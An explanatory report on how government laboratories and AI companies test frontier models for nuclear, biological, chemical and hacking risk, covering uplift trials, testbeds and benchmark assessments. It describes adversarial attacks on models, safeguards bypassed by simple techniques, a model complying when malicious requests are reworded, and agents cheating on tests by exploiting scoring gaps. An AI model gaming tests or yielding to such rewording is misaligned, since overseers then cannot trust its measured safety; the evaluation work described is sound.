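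Nobody can count the concerning conversations that the classifier missed, because they look like ordinary ones. The classifier also covered only part of the traffic. If it examined a fifth of the traffic and caught 94.8% of the concerning conversations there, it would catch only about 19% of all concerning conversations. Anthropic may have extended it to more traffic since then.

Outsiders also depend on the company to keep its safeguards running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large failure to do so in 2026. A good test result would not have revealed this failure, though it involved biological weapons and so is not evidence about the nuclear classifier.

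### The objection that Claude has no secrets to give away

Two months after the announcement, the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025) examined whether the plan would work. One of the critics was Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, considers Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and security theater, according to the institute. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and a classifier to stop it is pointless.

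The objection would also weaken the evidence from the red teaming. If NNSA's experts got nothing dangerous out of Claude, the model may have contained no dangerous information. The result would then not show that its safeguards could keep a model that did contain such information from revealing it.

People can work out secrets from public information. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public sources, and that the government classified his work. A paper design is far from a working bomb, which also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. But the case shows that keeping secrets out of a model's training data does not guarantee that they stay out of its answers.

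The strength of this reply depends on how well models reason. Anthropic's justification was that it had to keep watching for dangerous technical knowledge as models became more capable, which concerns future models as much as the ones NNSA had tested. Models have since improved a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports better mathematical and scientific reasoning than in earlier models. In biology and chemistry tests, however, the model still made order-of-magnitude errors and rarely produced new ideas. Someone trying to design a weapon would need to notice such errors, and the people most likely to do so also need the least help from a model.

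A second reply is that the classifier is meant to flag concerning conversations, not only secrets. A person who spends weeks asking Claude how to build a weapon may be worth investigating even if every answer is wrong. Khlaaf's argument does not apply to this use, but it does count against any suggestion that the classifier is the main thing preventing Claude's users from building a bomb.

NNSA could probably settle much of the disagreement, because its testers know whether Claude produced anything both correct and secret. The only public evidence is that NNSA considered a classifier worth its time, which is weak evidence that the agency took the risk seriously.

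### What companies report about nuclear tests

AI companies usually publish a system card or model card with a new model that describes how they tested it. These cards contain much less information about nuclear risks than about biological ones.

Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a heading that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has long sections on chemical and biological tests and no section on nuclear tests. Its thresholds for catastrophic risk cover chemical and biological weapons and the dangers of autonomous AI, but not nuclear weapons. The headings alone do not show whether anyone ran a nuclear test on Opus 4.6, or whether nuclear testing stopped between February and September.

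Anthropic gives more detail in the chemical and biological sections than in the nuclear one, explaining who took part, what they had to do and how they scored the model. The chemistry experts disagreed widely about how much the model helped. On a scale from 0 to 4, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. NNSA's experts may disagree just as much about nuclear questions, but a one-line conclusion wouldn't show it.

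OpenAI has reported tests of its models' nuclear knowledge that it organised itself. In December 2024, it had nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects question a version of its reasoning model o1 that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team found the specialists, and the company screened them for experience in industry and government. Before starting, they learned OpenAI's definitions of low, medium, high and critical risk. The test was more searching than a quiz because the specialists could follow up on the model's answers.

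OpenAI also gave o1 the two sets of multiple-choice questions that it later used for its deep research tool. OpenAI reported that on the easier set, which covers subjects such as reactor physics and enrichment, the released version of o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20%, while the version without refusals did about as well as an earlier preview of o1. The questions are useful for comparing models but much less useful for measuring danger, because the right answer is among the choices and the model only has to pick it out. These tests are also two years old and do not show how OpenAI examines its current models.

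The main difference from NNSA's work is who could assess the answers. Specialists with government experience may well recognise a dangerous reply, but an assessment without classified information is limited, as OpenAI acknowledged when it tested deep research.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) groups nuclear information risks with chemical, biological and radiological ones in one of its four main risk areas. Google DeepMind kept this grouping in the April 2026 version of the framework, which sets "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. The grouping makes sense for managing the risks, because a company may use similar safeguards against all of them. But a reader who learns only that a model stayed below the level for the whole group cannot tell whether anyone tested it thoroughly on nuclear questions.

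Some of this silence is deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, has a group working on nuclear risks, and Anthropic said it would share its approach to the classifier through the forum. On its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the forum warns that publications on the subject could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it, so it publishes them only after experts have reviewed them. The concern is reasonable for test questions and answers, but it is harder to see why it should apply to the number of testers, the hours they spent, or whether they tested a model at all.

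An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the classifier. If they did, their classifiers would share any gaps in NNSA's list, and an approach that exploited one of those gaps would get past all of the classifiers.

### The 2026 dispute with the government

On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The government usually reserves that penalty for companies from adversarial countries, such as China's Huawei, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic lift its restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused because it feared the military would use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons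 that fire without human involvement.

The Pentagon formally confirmed the designation in early March. According to Fortune (2026), it said a supplier must not restrict the lawful use of a critical capability, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would challenge the decision in court. The Next Web reported in October that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation in September and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

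The dispute, though unrelated to NNSA's tests, put them at risk in two ways. Trump's instruction covered federal agencies in general, including DOE. Hegseth also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do business with Anthropic. Some of DOE's contractor-run laboratories do research for the Pentagon, so the announcement, read broadly, could cover them too.

In July 2025, Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore would make Claude available to the entire laboratory, about 10,000 people, for research on subjects from nuclear deterrence to materials. Livermore could in principle do this scientific work with another company's model, but NNSA's red teaming has to test Claude itself because its purpose is to find out what Claude knows.

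An NNSA spokesperson said that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). An order to stop working with a company's technology seems broad enough to cover testing its models for danger, although testing a model is not quite the same as using it, and DOE could have decided to continue the tests. Trump gave agencies six months to phase out Claude, a period that ended in late August.

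There appears to have been no public statement since March on whether NNSA continued, paused or stopped testing Claude. Anthropic's September card has no nuclear section, which is consistent with all three. The classifier was probably finished before the dispute, since Anthropic had already listed building it among its past projects with DOE.

Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA's help, but keeping it up to date would be harder. The list of indicators came from red teaming that began with Claude 3 Sonnet, and a much more capable model may be able to help in ways those tests did not reveal. Without further work by NNSA, Anthropic has no lawful way to check its newer models against classified nuclear weapons information.

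## Trials with people: biology and working scientists

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so researchers can study much of a model's biological risk in the open, with volunteers. Building a nuclear bomb requires scarce material that governments control, whereas biological agents can multiply and working with them takes mostly common equipment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that practical skill is therefore one of the main barriers for an untrained person. An uplift trial can show whether a model helps someone overcome that barrier, which a quiz cannot.

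### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with similar experience and randomly assign each to one of two groups. One group can use the AI model and the internet, while the other, the control group, has only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and the researchers score both groups the same way, ideally without knowing who was in which. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results.

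If participants could choose their group, the more skilled or motivated might all choose the one using the model, and the researchers would attribute the effects of their skill or motivation to the model. Random assignment spreads such differences only roughly evenly across both groups, and in a small trial several of the most capable people can easily land in the same group.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 30% of the people with the model complete a task and 20% of those without it. How much this proves depends on the size of the groups:

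| People in each group | Completed with the model | Completed without it | True uplift compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | −28 to +48 points |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | −2 to +22 points |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | +6 to +14 points |

The ranges use the usual 95% standard and are only approximate for the smallest trial. With ten people in each group, the model could seriously hinder people or more than triple their success rate. Even with 100 in each group, the researchers could not quite rule out that the model made no difference.

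Safety trials can also miss rare successes. Suppose a model would let one novice in 100 finish a task that no novice could finish without it. A group of 100 novices using the model would have a 37% chance of producing no successes. Researchers would need about 300 novices to reduce that chance to 5%.

Volunteers carry out a harmless procedure that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon, since nobody can ask them to make a real one. Someone who fails at the procedure would probably fail at the dangerous version too, but success is harder to interpret because the dangerous version may have steps that the trial left out.

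### The Los Alamos–OpenAI evaluation

On July 10, 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of whether GPT-4o, which could handle images and speech as well as text, helped people do practical work in a biology laboratory. An earlier evaluation had found that GPT-4 helped slightly with written tasks related to biological threats. But a person who can describe a laboratory technique in writing may be unable to carry it out.

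OpenAI (2024) said the participants would be both experts and novices, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's announcement (2024) mentioned only experts. Participants would perform and troubleshoot standard procedures, such as growing cells or introducing genetic material into an organism, and the researchers would measure how much GPT-4o improved task completion and accuracy. Both announcements linked the study to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but the partnership outlasted the order.

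The published results come from a much smaller pilot, which Romero-Severson and colleagues reported in December 2025. They recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a three-day task. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Anyone who failed could try once more. The researchers checked the samples for the protein with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass.

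| Outcome | With o1 | Internet only | Chance of at least this many o1 successes if o1 made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 26% |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 50% |
| Protein confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 50% |

The last column, calculated from the counts, shows how often random assignment alone would put that many of the successful people in the o1 group. None of the three results is nearly strong enough to show uplift, and Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the study was too small for statistical significance. Five months before the paper, Los Alamos National Laboratory was less careful, writing in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) that the findings showed ways AI could raise novices' skills. The data are compatible with that, but also with no effect.

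The design had two other weaknesses. An expert gave participants some help when they got stuck, so the trial did not test o1 or the internet on its own. Most of the control group also finished within two attempts, which left little room for o1 to outperform the internet.

The pilot was more informative about how people used the model. The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, as announced. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly used the text instead. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, though some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers suggest that models could refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. That might hinder malicious novices, but also students new to a laboratory.

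Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should drop formal significance tests because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. They recommend recording in detail how participants succeed and fail instead. Detailed observation is the better way to find out why a model helps, but random assignment and large groups are designed to deal with variation between people, and a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release also needs to know how much it helps. The researchers do want larger studies, and suggest at least 100 people in the model group if the imagined attacker is very persistent.

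Los Alamos paid for the pilot through its Laboratory Directed Research and Development programme, which funds projects the laboratory chooses itself, and through a fellowship for the lead author. OpenAI provided access to its models. The partnership does not appear to have published any results for experts or any larger trial. The missing results for experts would be valuable because a trained biologist is more likely to notice when a model is wrong and needs less help to become dangerous.

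### The largest laboratory trial

The strongest completed trial came from outside the national laboratories. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. The funders included Sentinel Bio and the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum.

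The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and paid them by the hour. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came closer to measuring what they could do than what the public could get from them. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

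Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

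The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial around completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and an outside panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

This is weak evidence that the models were useless. So few people finished that the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that, given the control group's low success rate, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

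Participants with models did better on most of the other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was wider and statistically significant among participants who attended nearly every session, but this was one of several comparisons, and each additional comparison makes it likelier that one will look significant by chance. Participants with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

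The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by more people in the model group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anybody who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few capable people can produce a lead at every step.

Because the data were sparse, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best interpretation is that AI access had a modest benefit, though it may have had none. The upper limit is probably more useful for policy, because it indicates that a very large effect on novices is unlikely, at least with those models.

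The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They did much worse on a DNA assembly task, often giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show hand movements.

AI companies have released much stronger models since the summer of 2025, and people have had more practice using them, so a repeat of the trial would probably give a higher estimate. But success would be rarer in the real world than in the trial, which left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one continuous process.

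The Frontier Model Forum's role deserves some suspicion, since a finding of little uplift benefits its members. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which commented on the design and authorised publication. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers wrote their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used the models, which left little opportunity to skew the results.

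The trial needed a laboratory suitable for moderately hazardous biological work, 153 volunteers and enough money to pay them for two months, but no classified information or supercomputer. National laboratories can meet these needs, but so can universities and private groups. The national laboratories' special advantage in biology would be in tasks too sensitive for a public trial.

### From the computer to the bench

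Models help novices far more on computer-based problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people without a scientific background and 47 with scientific training and programming experience, all new to biology, to work on eight sets of these problems. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without.

This result is consistent with Active Site's because the tasks differ. A novice working on a computer can often submit the model's answer unchanged, but a novice at the bench has to recognise a bad answer, notice that the cells look unhealthy and keep a sample free of contamination for days. High scores on written questions are therefore a poor guide to what a beginner can do in a laboratory, although they may be a better guide to what a model could do for somebody who already has the practical skills.

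However, laboratory trials are too slow to replace written tests. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that each trial takes weeks to months, so nobody could run one for every new model. They propose a few large trials, perhaps run jointly by several institutions, to find the points where a model makes a difference. Researchers could then turn those points into automated tests for each new model.

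### Draft guidance from NIST

The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISSI, is now working on common methods. On November 24, 2026, it published a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026; SP 2400-801), too late for the Los Alamos pilot or Active Site's trial to have followed it. The recommendations are not final, and NIST is accepting comments until February 22, 2027. Six months before the draft, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) described methodological problems with uplift trials and possible solutions in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*.

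The two laboratory trials show why common methods would be useful. Los Alamos let an expert help people who were stuck, and Active Site did not. The difference between their rates, 60% and 5%, therefore reflects the help and the difficulty of the tasks at least as much as the models.

Task difficulty is especially hard to get right. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a task most people can complete leaves no room for uplift. Active Site's core tasks nearly met this condition, but almost nobody with a model could complete them either, so the trial had too few successes to compare. Both groups of researchers favour scoring each stage separately, which partly solves this problem. The Los Alamos researchers would also let participants attempt each stage even if they had failed the one before, so that an early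 mistake would not hide any help the model might have given later.

### The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session

DOE's laboratories have also gathered evidence from their own scientists on a much larger scale, but without a control group. On February 28, 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own research. According to OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*, they asked more than 4,000 research questions in over 20,000 prompts, or about 13 prompts per scientist.

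Participants needed deep technical knowledge of their field and some experience with generative AI. They arrived with prepared questions, recorded the models' answers and judged them. Argonne National Laboratory (2025) described the output as a "first-pass proxy" for the effect these tools might have on science.

Expert judgment is a sensible way to assess answers to unsolved research problems, because no answer key exists and somebody who has worked on a problem for years can quickly spot a plausible mistake. Some participants could also compare the models' output with their own work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025), Russell Bent, a mathematician at Los Alamos, was impressed after asking the models for code to simulate natural gas pipelines, and he planned to check it against versions he had written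 himself.

Many others were also impressed, but without a control group, the event couldn't measure uplift, because nobody knows how far the same scientists would have got in a day with a search engine and their colleagues. Impressions can also change over time, which a one-day event can't capture. In Active Site's trial, participants with models thought less of the models' help in the eighth week than in the second, while participants without them became more convinced that they were missing something useful.

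The published record consists mostly of such impressions, along with counts of people, questions and prompts. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025), and OpenAI, in *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session*, both promised a follow-up report on the findings, but no scientific report with accuracy scores appears to have come out. A one-day workshop is enough to produce such a report. Oak Ridge held one at which 14 teams tried several models on problems in nuclear energy, and the resulting paper, *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025), reports that the models were strongest at early exploration and at summarising the literature.

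The rules of the AI Jam, set out in Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), may help to explain the lack of published results. The collected prompts and answers are shared only among the participants, the laboratories and the AI companies. The companies can flag material from sessions with their own models for removal, and they review any publication that uses the collection. Nobody may publish a result about a named model unless all the participating companies agree. These terms are understandable for a research partnership but would be unacceptable in a safety evaluation, where the public most needs to know which model failed.

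The event was a poor test of how dangerous the models were. The organisers told participants to avoid questions that required confidential or sensitive information, which excluded much of what a weapons expert would want to ask. Because the participants were experts, the event also couldn't measure how much a model could help a novice. Measuring how much it helps an expert would have required a comparison group and tasks related to misuse.

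Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *National labs, industry host ‘jam session’ to test AI models* gives another purpose for the event, which was to lay the groundwork for benchmark problems that researchers could use to test later models. Four thousand real research questions would be an excellent start, but the rules also let the AI companies train their models on the collection. A model trained on a question and a scientist's notes on the answer may score well on that question without being any better at science.

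## Automated tests and simulated systems

Evaluators depend on automated tests to keep up with new models. Some tests are lists of questions with an answer key, and others score what a model does in a simulated system. DOE's laboratories have mostly built simulated systems and tools for attacking models, while most published scores come from CAISI and its partners.

### How a testbed evaluation runs

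A testbed is most useful for testing AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and act over many steps. Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent could help to run a power grid. A simple evaluation might go like this:

1. The researchers simulate a grid with power stations, lines and customers, then take one line out of service so that another overloads.
2. They tell the agent to fix the overload and give it a few tools. It can read the power flows, adjust the power stations and disconnect customers, but it can't reach the scoring program.
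3. After each action, the simulator recalculates the state of the grid and returns it to the agent. A log records every step.
4. The scoring program checks the final state. The researchers repeat the test many times, because the same model can act differently on each run.

The scoring rule matters as much as the simulation. If the program only checks for overloaded lines, the agent can pass by cutting off power to a town. Researchers also need the log to tell whether an agent worked out the answer or guessed. They can use the same simulation to measure danger as well as usefulness by telling the agent to cause an overload instead of fixing one.

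### Livermore's Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

Lawrence Livermore developed two testbeds with DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER). The first, Mjölnir, launched in April 2026 and tests AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. According to CESER (2026), users upload a model and run various attacks on it. For example, an attacker might slightly alter sensor readings to make a model predict the wrong electricity demand.

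Mjölnir estimates how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker gets in. Users can run the same attacks on several models and see which is most robust, and by how much. CESER intends the testbed for utilities, grid operators, technology vendors and research institutions, among others.

Mjölnir mainly addresses attacks on AI models. Stormbreaker, which followed in July, extends it to language models and agents, including ones that someone might use to attack the grid. It covers power systems and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

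According to CESER (2026), an agent's performance depends on at least six things: the model, its system instructions, the user's prompt, any guidance on skills, the available tools and the environment. An ordinary benchmark changes only the model, but the other five can matter a good deal. When the Commerce Department's center, then called CAISI, tested a Chinese model on mathematics, scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt from its developer (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

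One of Stormbreaker's two ways to deal with this is "configuration transfer", in which the user changes one or more of the six components, keeps the rest fixed and measures the effect. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since five options for each component give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Changing one component at a time from a single starting point takes only 25 tests, but it would miss a tool that helps only when the agent also has the right instructions.

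In "limit discovery", the user makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. A single failure is poor evidence of a limit, because a model that succeeds 90% of the time at every level of difficulty has a 65% chance of failing at least once in the first ten levels (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The user needs several runs at each level to tell a real limit from bad luck.

CESER published no scores with either announcement, and neither testbed appears to have public results for a named model. The testbeds are therefore evidence that Livermore can run such tests, but not that any model is safe or unsafe. Utilities have good reason to keep their own results private, since these could show an attacker where to start. Livermore could publish results for open-weight models tested on an invented grid, where that reason would not apply.

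### Oak Ridge's Lantern and Photon

The Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) studies the weaknesses of AI systems. ORNL founded it to address threats that already exist as governments and industries adopt AI. The center examines hardware, software, data and human procedures as well as models, according to ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Its research covers systems that process images, language, maps and biometric data, so only part of it concerns frontier models.

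The center's two main tools search for adversarial attacks, which are changes to an input that make a model give the wrong output. In a common version, the attacker starts with an input *x* that the model handles correctly and looks for a change *δ* that makes the model get *x* + *δ* wrong. The attacker keeps *δ* below a maximum size *ε* so that a person would hardly notice it. The result depends on settings such as *ε* and the number of attempts.

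Users of Lantern choose these settings, try the attack and adjust it. CSIAC's *Lantern*, an article from a Defense Department information center, describes this as a way for users to apply their subject knowledge to an attack. For example, someone who interprets satellite images may know which details a model is likely to confuse.

Photon, which automates the search for vulnerabilities in AI systems, was built by Oak Ridge from DeepHyper, a tool first used for training large neural networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*. ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* reports that it runs many attack scenarios at once on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*, Edmon Begoli, the center's director, said that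 people need months to do such an assessment, while an agency may want to deploy a system within a month. The center's partners include the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

Searching for attacks on AI models is a good use of a supercomputer. A failed search is weak evidence that a model is safe, but the evidence is stronger if Oak Ridge has tried a great many attacks. But running a model on Frontier requires a copy of its parameters, so Photon is presumably easier to use on open-weight models than on the closed models of American companies.

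Oak Ridge has published descriptions of both tools but apparently no attack success rates for named frontier models. Such rates would not show how much harm a model could do, because an easily fooled model may know nothing dangerous.

### DualChem

Question-based tests are better suited to measuring dangerous knowledge. DualChem, which Scale AI released in October 2026, has 600 questions on laboratory chemistry. Scale, a company that builds AI tests and training data, developed it under a research agreement with CAISSI. CAISSI chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

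Chemists wrote questions that could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Evaluators with PhD-level expertise reviewed the questions, and government specialists advised on the scope and categories. Scale did not name the specialists' agencies, so it is unclear whether DOE chemists took part.

Scale ran the questions on more than 30 models. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reported that the models averaged about 50% accuracy and the best reached about 67%. In a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use chemistry tasks without a model and 48% with one.

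That is an uplift of 16 percentage points, but the people with a model did about as well as an average model does alone, so they may have done little more than copy its answers. The comparison also leaves out complete beginners, although Sehwag told FedScoop that Scale wanted to study how much a model could help a novice.

Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and then answered it anyway. This is not always a mistake, because every question in DualChem has a plausible innocent use, and a model that refused them all would be useless to a chemist. More worryingly, the models did not seem to weigh the danger against the benefit. Sehwag expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

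Training a model to detect danger may not change how it responds, which is a problem for companies that rely on the model's own refusals. A separate safety classifier could block the answer, but it would need to rate severity more accurately than these models did.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

The Commerce Department's center has published several assessments of Chinese models. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The center's July report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, shows in detail how these assessments work.

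CAISI downloaded the model's parameters and ran it on its own cloud servers. To check the set-up, it first reproduced some of the developer's published scores. It reached the American models through cloud services and, for the ability tests, had the companies' outer safeguards switched off. The scores below are percentages and come from five of the nine tests:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
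|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (public) | Turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (public) | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite programs in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | Fix real software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
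| GPQA Diamond (public) | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

CAISI combined results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

When a model's ability score equals a task's difficulty score, the model has a 50% chance of success. CAISI scaled its charts so that 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. Solving a hard task is therefore stronger evidence of ability than solving an easy one. A single score can hide the fact that a model is good at mathematics but bad at hacking, so CAISI calculated a separate scale for hacking.

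GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In hacking, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its short hacking tasks, but closer to the older Opus 4.5 on long ones.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so these results show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

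CAISI mentioned no DOE laboratory in the report. It finished the work 22 days after Z.ai released the model, without using classified information or a government supercomputer, so this kind of test gives little reason to involve the national laboratories. But the report contains no nuclear test. DOE would be responsible for such a test under its 2024 agreement with Commerce, and it has not said publicly whether it ran one.

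Such rankings date quickly. By September, CAISI had rated Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, also ran their own simulated tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

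### What simulations leave out

A simulation can make an attack look easier than it would be in reality. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers had Kimi K3, a Chinese model, attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

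Nobody was defending the network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route for the attacker. The result shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network once it has initial access, but not that it could break into a bank's network.

Details missing from a simulation can also make an AI system look safer than it is. Some grid simulations use a simplified calculation that ignores changes in voltage. In such a simulation, an agent could get a perfect score for relieving an overloaded line with a change that would leave voltages dangerously low on a real grid.

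Tests on physical equipment can reveal some of what a simulation leaves out. Idaho National Laboratory offers its full-scale test grid for testing control systems that use AI. The grid handles up to 138 kilovolts, a common voltage for transmission lines, and few organisations could build one like it. Physical tests are slower than simulations and can damage the equipment, so a sensible approach is to run thousands of cases in simulation and try the most important ones on the grid.

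### Leaked questions and outdated tests

Training text from the internet may include published test questions and their answers, which a model can memorize to score well. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Its developer, Z.ai, had placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

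Leaked questions could explain the wider gap on PortBench. Another possible explanation is that the two tests measure different skills and that SWE-bench Verified is easier, so good models get similar scores on it. GPQA Diamond has this problem too, as the four models in the table score within 5 points of one another.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology tests no longer provide useful information about what models can do. Models had recently improved mostly on the difficult tasks, which the researchers considered relevant to real risks. A test's average score can therefore change little while models improve at the tasks that matter for safety.

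Scale kept DualChem's questions private to avoid leaks, and the NSA's hacking benchmarks are classified, so outsiders can't check whether the questions are sensible or the answer key is right. Testing a closed model on a company's servers still means sending the company the questions. A laboratory can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but only if it can get the parameters.

### Cheating and deliberate failure

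An agent with internet access can look up the answer during a test, even if the question was never in its training data. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI described using an AI tool to search the center's old test logs for cheating. People then checked each case of successful cheating that the pair reported.

They count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what the task should measure and how the test works in practice. The model doesn't have to break a stated rule or know that it is doing anything wrong, because exploiting the gap makes the measurement invalid either way.

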